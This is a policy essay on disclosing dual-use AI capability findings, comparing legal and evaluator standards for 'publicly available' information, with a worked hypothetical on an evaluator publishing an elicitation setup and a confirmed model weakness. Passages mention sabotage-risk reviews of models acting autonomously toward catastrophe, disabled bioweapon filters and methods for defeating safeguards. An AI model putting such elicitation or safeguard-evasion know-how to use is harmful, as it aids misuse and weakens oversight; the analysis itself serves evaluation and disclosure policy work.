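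A more recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), used a baseline very close to California's. It defined material uplift as an increase in capability over what a person could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. The team, which included Amazon researchers, had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks, some using an unreleased model and others an ordinary search engine. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

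Experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 19 to 69 per cent of the plans written with its help, depending on the type of weapon. But the model improved plans enough to meet the study's criteria for material uplift only in the radiological domain, not in biology. The team says it added safeguards before wider release and that the model no longer met the criteria when retested.

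This result is useful for interpreting SB 53 because it suggests that a model can give expert-level help while adding little risk beyond what public sources already pose. A developer with similar results in biology could argue that public sources already offered help that was about as useful. The argument would be incomplete, since the experts rated plans and did not compare the model's answers with specific sources. The ratings are also only predictions of success, because nobody carried out the plans.

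A trial that compared people using a new model with people using a rival's model would not help a developer rely on California's exclusion, because the rival's model is also a foundation model and the exclusion covers only information available from other kinds of sources. Such a trial could still estimate what the new model adds when the rival's is already available.

### Whether developers should answer for library knowledge

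The argument for the exclusion is that developers should not be held responsible for information that anyone can find in a library. Without it, a developer might have to report a catastrophic risk because its model can explain a chemistry textbook chapter. Reports full of such risks would be less useful to officials trying to identify new dangers. The working group that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended asking whether AI models present risks beyond those from earlier technology such as search engines, and the exclusion is one way to do this.

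However, the definition already counts a risk only if the model would materially contribute to the disaster. If an attacker would have found the same information anyway, the model probably contributes little, so the risk probably wouldn't count even without the exclusion. The exclusion therefore makes the most difference when the information was public but the attacker would not have found or understood it without the model. This is true of many people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who are among those that risk assessors should worry about most.

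The best defense of the exclusion is that it gives developers more certainty. A developer can check what information is publicly accessible, but it can't easily know what a stranger would have found. That certainty is valuable when each violation can cost $1 million.

Critics can also object that facts are often less important than explanation. A model can try to work out why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, but are still limited by a lack of expertise and practical ability. The laboratory trial only partly supports the objection. People with AI got further through the procedures, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so a public video may sometimes explain more about manual work than a chatbot does.

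The strength of this objection depends on how much of a model's output developers compare with public sources at once. Suppose a beginner asks a model thirty questions over a month, and each answer closely resembles a passage in a public manual or forum post. Each answer on its own might fall under the exclusion, but no public source contains the whole conversation, in which the model selected the relevant information each time and adapted it to the beginner's last mistake.

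Comparing whole conversations better fits the committee's concern about synthesis and guidance. The exclusion would then not cover most extended troubleshooting, and the objection would be much weaker. If developers instead compare single sentences, they could exclude a large share of their models' output, because the models learned much of it from public text.

A developer that uses the exclusion carefully will need a record of which public sources match which dangerous answers. The developer should not publish this record, because it would save someone planning misuse a lot of searching. If the record is part of a document that the act requires the developer to publish, the developer can redact it for public safety but must keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then check whether the sources were accessible and as similar to the answers as the developer believed.

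## How AI evaluators decide what to publish

California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but developers still choose how much detail to include about each test. Evaluators have drafted their own guidelines for deciding how much to publish. Under these guidelines, the decision depends mostly on how much harm the information could do, and sometimes also on what is already public.

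### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief on biology tests sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Under the brief, evaluators should share information more widely only when they have "high confidence" that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An asterisk marks the items whose tier may change with the test's results.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
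|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' background, limitations, methods and results for public benchmarks, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | In-depth methods, full threat models\*, detailed results\*, elicitation\* |
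| 3 | Those responsible for making the model safe, such as its developer | Training data, private datasets, specific weaknesses in a model\* |

The Forum would, for example, hold back a main finding that confirmed a specific new biological threat. An example task moves out of the public tier if it contains hazardous details. Details of a weakness in a model can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. The set period makes little sense for a model with open weights, because people will still have working copies a year later.

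Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should publish more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability. Readers need good evidence to trust a reassuring claim, and the details of a failed attempt are less likely to help anyone cause harm. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This is sensible for each report on its own, but readers can compare reports. If a developer publishes forty pages on biology for one model and one page for the next, readers can guess that the second model's results were dangerous. The developer could prevent this only by doing what the CIA does and saying equally little in every case, but then nobody could check its claims that a model is safe.

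### Where public availability counts

Public availability affects the Forum's recommendations in two places. One is public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that anyone can obtain. The Forum recommends that evaluators who use them report their methods and results in full. Hiding the questions would achieve little. But a new model's score isn't public until the evaluator releases it, so the recommendation also rests on the assumption that releasing a score does little harm.

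Reporting benchmarks in full is valuable because outsiders can understand them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* calculated that benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of the biological tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks were the only tests with results that readers could clearly interpret, because developers had published too little about the others.

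Public availability also matters when evaluators decide whether to name the model. They can name one that is already publicly available, even if the results might help someone misuse it. The Forum concedes that naming the model may increase information hazards, but thinks it will let outside security experts work on the problem. This differs from the usual "already public" argument because the Forum expects some harm and accepts it to help defenders.

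The brief is not quite consistent here. A later passage says evaluators should not publish the name of a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, and it makes no exception for models already on the market. The two passages conflict when a popular model has a serious weakness. Following the later one seems safer, at least until the developer has had time to fix the weakness, because the evaluator can tell the developer privately.

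Elsewhere the brief uses hazard as its only test, so full threat models for the most severe dangers should stay mostly private, even if the evaluator assembled them entirely from newspapers and textbooks. This fits the idea that a synthesis can be more dangerous than its sources, though the Forum does not make that argument.

### A standard that asks developers to repeat themselves

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with advice from 23 experts. A reviewer gives a model report one point, half a point or nothing on each. The score measures how well developers describe their tests, so a report on bad tests can still score highly if it includes enough detail for readers to notice the flaws.

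Under STREAM, a developer gets no credit for information that appears only in another publication. If academics created a benchmark and measured how well human experts do on it, the developer must repeat those figures in its own report. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. A developer therefore can't leave out ordinary details of method just because they have already been published.

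In discussing hazards, STREAM addresses prior availability only in a footnote, which lists kinds of information that could be dangerous to share. One is detailed information about specific pathogens "that is not widely known", a qualification close to the "widely available" standard that Lewis and colleagues proposed for biology papers. Another is detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, apparently without the same qualification.

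STREAM and the Forum disagree most about elicitation. To get full credit under STREAM, a developer must describe its prompting methods, the tools it gave the model, the limits on computing time and any data used for extra training. The Forum would publish general principles or the number of hours spent, share more with trusted networks, and keep the specific training data private. STREAM's exception for sensitive details does cover methods for defeating safeguards.

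The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can trust a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompts and tools raised a model's scores to the level of much larger models, so a low score published with no account of the elicitation is weak evidence of safety. Readers can, however, believe that a high-scoring model is dangerous without learning how to repeat the result. Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by publishing elicitation methods that failed and withholding ones that worked, although a method that fails on one model may work on a later one.

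STREAM also shows developers how to redact well. In a mock test answer about a pathogen, it blacks out the dangerous steps and notes that there were four, totaling about 600 words. Readers can judge how demanding the task was without seeing the steps.

It is too early to say whether the STREAM standard has changed what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, but all three came out before STREAM existed.

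### Telling defenders first

A third proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about the order in which people find out about a capability. It adapts a practice of software researchers, who tell a vendor about a flaw before they tell the public. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups.

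In their scheme, whoever finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them. A defender might be an agency that protects power grids, a company that makes DNA to order, or the AI developer itself. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

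O'Brien and colleagues say the scheme can work only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- Malicious people don't yet know about the capability.
- They know about it but can't get a model that has it.

It is more useful for an evaluator to ask whether attackers know about an ability and have the model than to ask whether the result is "public". Suppose a company has shown a new hacking ability in a video but has not released the model. The result is public, but defenders still have time to prepare because attackers can't use the model. Now suppose a model has been free to download for six months and nobody but the evaluator has noticed what it can do. Keeping quiet while defenders prepare could still help, though someone else may notice at any time. If attackers have both the knowledge and the model, defenders still need a warning, but secrecy does little to help them.

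The scheme also needs people to make reports, and they have several reasons not to. Companies worry that officials will leak trade secrets or damage their reputations, and many employees and contractors have signed non-disclosure agreements. Testers may also fear prosecution. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it might face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, though O'Brien and colleagues say the legal questions are new. Without a channel they trust, some people may go straight to the public with what they found, which could alert those who would misuse it.

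The proposal relied partly on reporting duties in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had already complained that nobody faced a deadline for reporting a capability. A publication deadline would matter too, because information shared with defenders first might otherwise never be published. The Forum's 12-month period for unfixed weaknesses is one possible model.

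### What Anthropic withheld in 2026

Anthropic explained in its first Risk Report that it publishes a system card with each new model and, under a policy it adopted in 2026, a longer Risk Report every three to six months. These documents are fairly open about the main findings. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. That information could be useful both to people looking for a capable hacking assistant and to people defending networks.

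In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted passages that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, and others that would have revealed commercially sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic did not say whether it had checked if the redacted information was available elsewhere.

The best evidence about how Anthropic applies such reasons comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report's February and March versions.

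METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR assessed the redactions on four criteria:

- their general nature and scope
- whether it agreed with the stated reasons
- whether they struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
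- whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions reasonable overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

None of the four criteria covers prior availability, although a reviewer could consider it when weighing the public's interest. This hardly matters for commercial secrets, since a company has little reason to redact what its competitors can already read. It matters more for dangerous information, because a reader can't tell whether a redaction "for public safety" covers something new or something from a textbook.

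The availability of other models affects how large Anthropic says its risks are. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the August edition of Anthropic's report for estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists". A company can therefore argue that its model adds little risk because others are available, while withholding some of the evidence because it is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. These positions are compatible, but a reader who sees only the public version can't fully check either.

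These documents come from one company and don't show how other developers or government institutes decide what to withhold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a little information about three other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, except where its report says otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. Readers can infer from this that the redacted information probably wouldn't change those conclusions, but not why each company withheld it.

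### Sharing, caution and self-interest

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. The team had just described some tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of how it elicited the models' capabilities, and Christiano thought it should eventually share much more.

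His main reason is that people handle AI badly when they underestimate it. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't pay for good security, and governments tend to act only when they see what a system can do. Publishing test results helps outsiders most, because the people who build the models already have a good sense of their abilities.

The downside he considered was that better information might attract investment and speed up AI development. He expected some of that speedup to be temporary. He guessed that if better AI agents bring progress forward by a day now, progress will be about half a day slower later, because someone will already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation later, when systems are more powerful, is worth about two days now. On those numbers, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now (½ × 2 = 1). Overall, he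 made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

Christiano acknowledged that his argument was incomplete, and these numbers are one person's intuitions. The larger problem is that he was writing mainly about AI systems escaping human control, so his estimate of the harm from publishing does not include a reader using the published elicitation setup to get help with a weapon. His argument applies fairly well to publishing scores and general findings in biology, but not to publishing transcripts and working prompts.

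His point that no option is safe by default is still a good reply to the Forum, whose tiers require no justification for silence. If an evaluator keeps quiet about a capability and hospitals or network operators fail to prepare for it, the silence has also done harm. The best argument for caution is that an evaluator can usually publish later but can't take back what it has published. That supports waiting for a fix or warning defenders privately first, but it is a weaker reason for withholding something indefinitely.

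The other objection to caution is that companies benefit from it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways a company can manage evidence about its own risks. It can influence which research gets done, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years.

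A developer could misuse the idea of an information hazard for any of these purposes. It would be a better excuse than most, because the developer could make critics who demand the evidence look reckless. Ezell and Bucknall's examples from other industries show that companies have had the motive and the means. That is a reason for outside checks, but it doesn't prove that AI companies are doing the same.

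However, Anthropic has disclosed a failure that a company interested only in its reputation would have had good reason to leave out. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors responsible for vetting them screened them inadequately. Anthropic published the failure after the gap had closed, which is roughly what the Forum recommends for weaknesses in models. Still, one embarrassing disclosure can't show how many others a company has decided against.

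### Who can check a claim about availability

A developer that says a dangerous answer is already public can't safely prove it by citing the source. If it says the answer is *not* public, it is claiming that no source exists, and testing that claim requires knowing what to search for. Checking either claim requires someone who has seen the withheld text and whom readers have reason to trust.

STREAM relies on a third party's statement for this, and METR's work shows what such a reviewer can find. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of them had never directly answered the question. Readers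 of the public version could not have discovered this. METR learned it from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The arrangement has limits, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the same review. It made no redactions, though, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none appeared. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests. In future reviews, METR hopes to allow companies to redact sensitive details but not give them a general veto.

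A reviewer also needs expertise in the subject. METR says it lacks the relevant knowledge of biological weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. It would therefore be a poor judge of whether a laboratory procedure was already in the open literature. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, urges the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent assessments in this area. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's August report had not done so.

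A government institute may have the necessary experts, and it can compare a withheld answer with classified material as well as public sources. But companies that fear leaks may not want to share everything with it, and an institute has its own reasons for secrecy.

With a suitable reviewer, the check need not take much work. Suppose a developer has a private list of 200 dangerous answers that it considers already public, with a source for each. The reviewer picks 30 at random, looks for each source without help, and judges whether it contains the same information. If a tenth of the list were wrong, she would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in the sample (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). She could publish the error rate and keep the list private. She could also record how long each source took to find, because readers could judge marginal risk better from those times than from the word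 "public".

The developer and the reviewer may still disagree about whether a source is close enough to the model's answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a similar dispute, in which a company and its contracted evaluator disagree about how serious a finding is. A reviewer can at least publish the disagreement and say how much it matters, as METR does, without printing the disputed text.

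## One capability report judged by each test

Suppose an independent evaluator in the United States has tested a large developer's model, which is already on sale, and wants to publish what she found. She, the report and all its numbers are invented, and the subject could be any dual-use field. The report has five parts, and for each she can give some reason to call it already public:

- A score on a benchmark whose questions anyone can download. Nobody has published this model's score before.
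- An elicitation setup, consisting of prompts and scripts much like the code in another group's online repository. The repository has no password, but no search engine lists it, and the group has sent the address to only a few colleagues.
- Ten examples from a restricted dataset, with the model's answers, which match the dataset's own. Anyone who signs the owner's terms can have the dataset. The terms let people discuss the questions but not pass on copies, though the owner has agreed to let her print these ten.
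- A synthesis in which the model combined findings from twelve open papers into one working method. None of the papers describes the whole method.
- Confirmation that a weakness in the model is real. People have described it in detail on an open forum for specialists, but the developer has neither commented nor fixed it.

### Thirty verdicts

The table gives the status of each part on the day before she publishes. Two columns apply a rule beyond its proper use. Official acknowledgment concerns federal agencies, so here the developer takes the agency's place. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case concerned nuclear weapons. In the column for the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, "public" means the Forum would generally recommend publishing the part, and "not public" means it would share the part more narrowly.

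| Part | Patent law | Commerce export rules | *Progressive* reasoning | Official acknowledgment | SB 53 exclusion | Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Not public | Not applicable | Not public | Not public | Not applicable | Public |
| Elicitation setup | Not public | Unclear | Not public | Not public | Not applicable | Not public |
| Dataset examples | Public | Not public | Unclear | Not applicable | Unclear | Unclear |
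| Synthesis of papers | Unclear | Unclear | Not public | Not applicable | Not public | Not public |
| Confirmed weakness | Public | Not applicable | Not public | Not public | Not applicable | Not public |

Only three of the thirty cells are marked "public", and no part has that label under more than one standard. A lawyer could dispute several of the cells.

The score is new, so the evaluator can't call it already public. She doesn't need to do so to report it, because the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results on public benchmarks in full. The Commerce rules probably don't cover a bare number. California's exclusion covers only information that a model "outputs", and she calculated the score herself.

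The elicitation setup is not public under most of the standards that apply to it. The exception is the Commerce rules, which do not clearly cover an open page that only a few people know about. Her code is also only similar to the repository's. If the repository were public, this difference would hardly matter in patent law, because the USPTO lets examiners rely on an online document for everything it "would have reasonably suggested" to a skilled reader. Even small differences in the code could matter under official acknowledgment, which requires the earlier disclosure to match.

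Patent law and the Commerce rules give opposite answers about the dataset, because only Commerce requires that readers be free to pass the information on. If the terms also required secrecy, the patent cell would change to "unclear" or "not public". Warren would probably have wanted to know who had the dataset, and he could have learned only part of that from the signatures. SB 53 doesn't define "publicly accessible". The Forum's brief doesn't explain whether a dataset that anyone can sign for belongs with its public example tasks or its private datasets.

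All twelve papers behind the synthesis are public, but their combination may not be. A patent examiner can reject a claim by combining several documents, but only if the result would have been obvious to a skilled person. The Commerce definition doesn't mention combinations. Warren gave weight to the skill that goes into a synthesis, which counts against calling this one public. No single paper contains the method in a substantially similar form, which is the test under SB 53.

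The standards differ most on the confirmed weakness. Patent courts have counted a post to an online newsgroup as a publication, and a detailed description can count even if no one has vouched for it. Under official acknowledgment, only the developer's own statement would count. The government took a similar view in the *Progressive* case, where it dismissed the published articles as a "literature of speculation", according to Warren. The Forum's brief is stricter still and restricts even a statement that a model can be exploited, without the model's name or the method, to trusted networks. She would have to tell the developer privately and wait for a fix or an agreed date.

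### What the report adds to the repository

The evaluator needs to know how many more people would use the elicitation setup if she printed it, whatever its legal status. Suppose 1,000 people are interested in misusing the model and can run the setup. Without her report, 20 of them would find the repository and use the setup. With the report, 150 would use it, including those 20.

The report therefore adds 130 users (150 − 20), raising the share of the group using the setup from 2 to 15 per cent. The table's labels would be the same if she withheld the report, because they all describe the repository before publication.

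*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar method for cyberattacks. It estimates a baseline risk, assuming attackers make no significant use of AI, and then estimates the added risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. It builds separate scenarios for different types of attacker and target. The evaluator should separate her 1,000 people in the same way, because some users are more dangerous than others.

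For example, the 20 people who found the repository unaided may be unusually persistent. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident with the setup, while each of the 130 newcomers has a 1 per cent chance. The expected number of incidents rises from 1 (20 × 0.05) to 2.3 (1 + 130 × 0.01). The report therefore multiplies use by 7.5 but expected harm by only 2.3. This assumes that the report doesn't help the original 20, for instance by confirming that the code works.

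With other numbers, publication adds almost nothing:

| Circumstances | Users without the report | Users with the report | Added users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 150 | 130 |
| A popular forum already links to the repository | 146 | 150 | 4 |
| The report describes the setup in general terms, without the code or address | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Only five of the 1,000 have the necessary hardware | 3 | 5 | 2 |

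The report adds four users if a forum has already spread the link, because nearly everyone who would use the setup already has it. The "already public" argument is sound in that case. The report also adds four users if no forum has spread the link and she leaves out the code, but only because she has withheld the useful part. The argument is false in this second case. Patent law would probably treat the repository as public in the first case but not in the second, although the number of added users is the same.

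The risk she adds also depends on when she publishes. Suppose a search engine is likely to list the repository in six months, and 140 people would use it after that even if she published nothing. Publishing now would add 130 users for the first six months and 10 after that. Waiting six months would remove most of the risk she adds. It would not stop 120 people from finding the repository through the search engine, so she should also ask its owners to take it down.

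As Kapoor and colleagues point out, she can also measure marginal risk against a hypothetical alternative, such as a more restricted release, instead of the status quo. Her realistic alternative to printing the code may be a general description, which leads to 24 users. Printing the code would add 126 users to that, and she can weigh them against what other evaluators would gain from being able to rerun her test.

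She can't work out from any of this how many added users are too many. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they use marginal risk, to avoid the "boiling frog" effect. For example, twenty-five reports that each add four different users would add 100 in total.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises looking, at a minimum, for "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which it defines as anything greater than detectable. Four added users would not meet this definition, because if each of the 1,000 people independently has a 2 per cent chance of using the repository, the total will typically vary by about four by chance (√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4). An increase of 130 would be obvious. But four extra users could matter a great deal if any one of them could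 kill thousands of people, so this definition suits moderate harms better than extreme ones.

The estimate can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later, and it proposes explicit triggers for a new comparison. A more capable model that works with the same setup would be a sensible trigger for the evaluator, because even if the report still added 130 users, each of them could do more with it.

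### Why the standards disagree

| Standard | Purpose | Whose access counts | Who has to make the case | Is one open copy enough? | Can publicity be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent law | Stop inventors from taking back what the public has | Skilled, interested people | Whoever challenges the patent | Yes, if they can find it | No |
| Commerce export rules | Control exports but leave publication free | The public | The definition does not say | Yes, if readers can pass it on | Probably not |
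| *Progressive* reasoning | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Foreign weapons programmes | The government, in principle | No | Warren thought so |
| Official acknowledgment | Let agencies keep secrets after leaks | Nobody's; the source of the disclosure matters | The requester, at first | Only if the agency released it | Not after the agency's own release |
| SB 53 exclusion | Spare developers from reporting library knowledge | The public, undefined | The developer decides first | Probably | The act does not say |
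| Forum's tiers | Let readers check tests without spreading hazards | People who might misuse the information | Whoever wants to share more widely | Not by itself | The brief does not say |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, as it often is for obscure documents. Suppose nobody logged visits to the repository, and the evidence about who could have found the report is evenly balanced. In a patent case, the challenger would lose. In a freedom-of-information case, the requester would lose too because, as Childs noted, they must first point to specific public information that appears to duplicate the secret. In the *Progressive* case, the government carried a heavy burden, but Warren still counted the uncertainty about who had read the two laboratory reports against the magazine.

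The winners were a patent owner, an agency and the government, and each time the side claiming that the information was public lost. The Forum's demand for "high confidence" before wider sharing has much the same effect. If the evaluator's reason for publishing is that the information was already available, it seems fair that she should have to show that it was.

SB 53 is more lenient. The developer first decides what is public, and the state's Attorney General would have to sue to challenge that decision. In AGORA's copy, the act's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that searched carefully but wrongly concluded that an answer was public might therefore have a defence.

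A single copy open to the public, like the thesis in Freiburg, can be enough to make information publicly available under patent law, but it is weak evidence about misuse because it may have had no readers.

The standards also differ on removal. If the owners delete the repository tomorrow, its patent status on earlier dates stays the same. The Commerce definition in the eCFR covers information that "has been made available", which suggests deletion would not reverse publication under it either. Warren, by contrast, thought taking the two reports off the library's shelves might still have protected the secret.

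The evaluator's report becomes riskier to publish if the repository is deleted. Suppose only 3 of the 1,000 people saved a copy before the owners deleted it. If 150 people would still use the setup after reading her report, the report now adds 147 users instead of 130. A deleted source may still count as public in law, but that is a poor reason to reprint its contents.

### Evidence worth borrowing

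Although the standards disagree, lawyers and patent examiners collect evidence that a reviewer of the report could use:

- Dated archive captures. The Wayback Machine stamps each copy of a page with the original address and the time to the second, which dates the page but does not show that anyone could have found it. The reviewer should not ask the archive to capture the unlisted repository, because that would create another public copy. A private copy with a dated note is safer.
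- A recorded search. USPTO policy requires examiners to record where they searched and what they found. The reviewer could write down the search terms, the tools, the date and how long it took to find each source.
- An exact match between source and result. The reviewer should compare the part with its source line by line and mark what is missing. When examiners cite only an abstract, the USPTO lets them rely on only the abstract's text. The same discipline would stop someone from calling a method public after reading twelve abstracts.
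- The terms of access. The reviewer should save the terms as they stood on the day, including who could sign, whether they had to keep the material secret, and whether they could pass it on. In patent law, an organisation that merely intended to keep its internal documents confidential has not done enough; it needs a policy or an agreement.

A recorded search can also test the evaluator's estimate that only 20 people in 1,000 would find the repository. She could recruit 30 trusted people with the relevant skills, tell them what the setup does but not where it is, and give each a day to look. All 30 would fail more than half the time if the true rate were 2 per cent (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), but less than 1 per cent of the time if it were 15 per cent (0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.008).

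Thirty failures would therefore be good evidence that the repository is hard to find, though they would not rule out a success rate of 2 per cent. Someone planning a crime might also search for much longer than a day, or know one of the colleagues who have the link.
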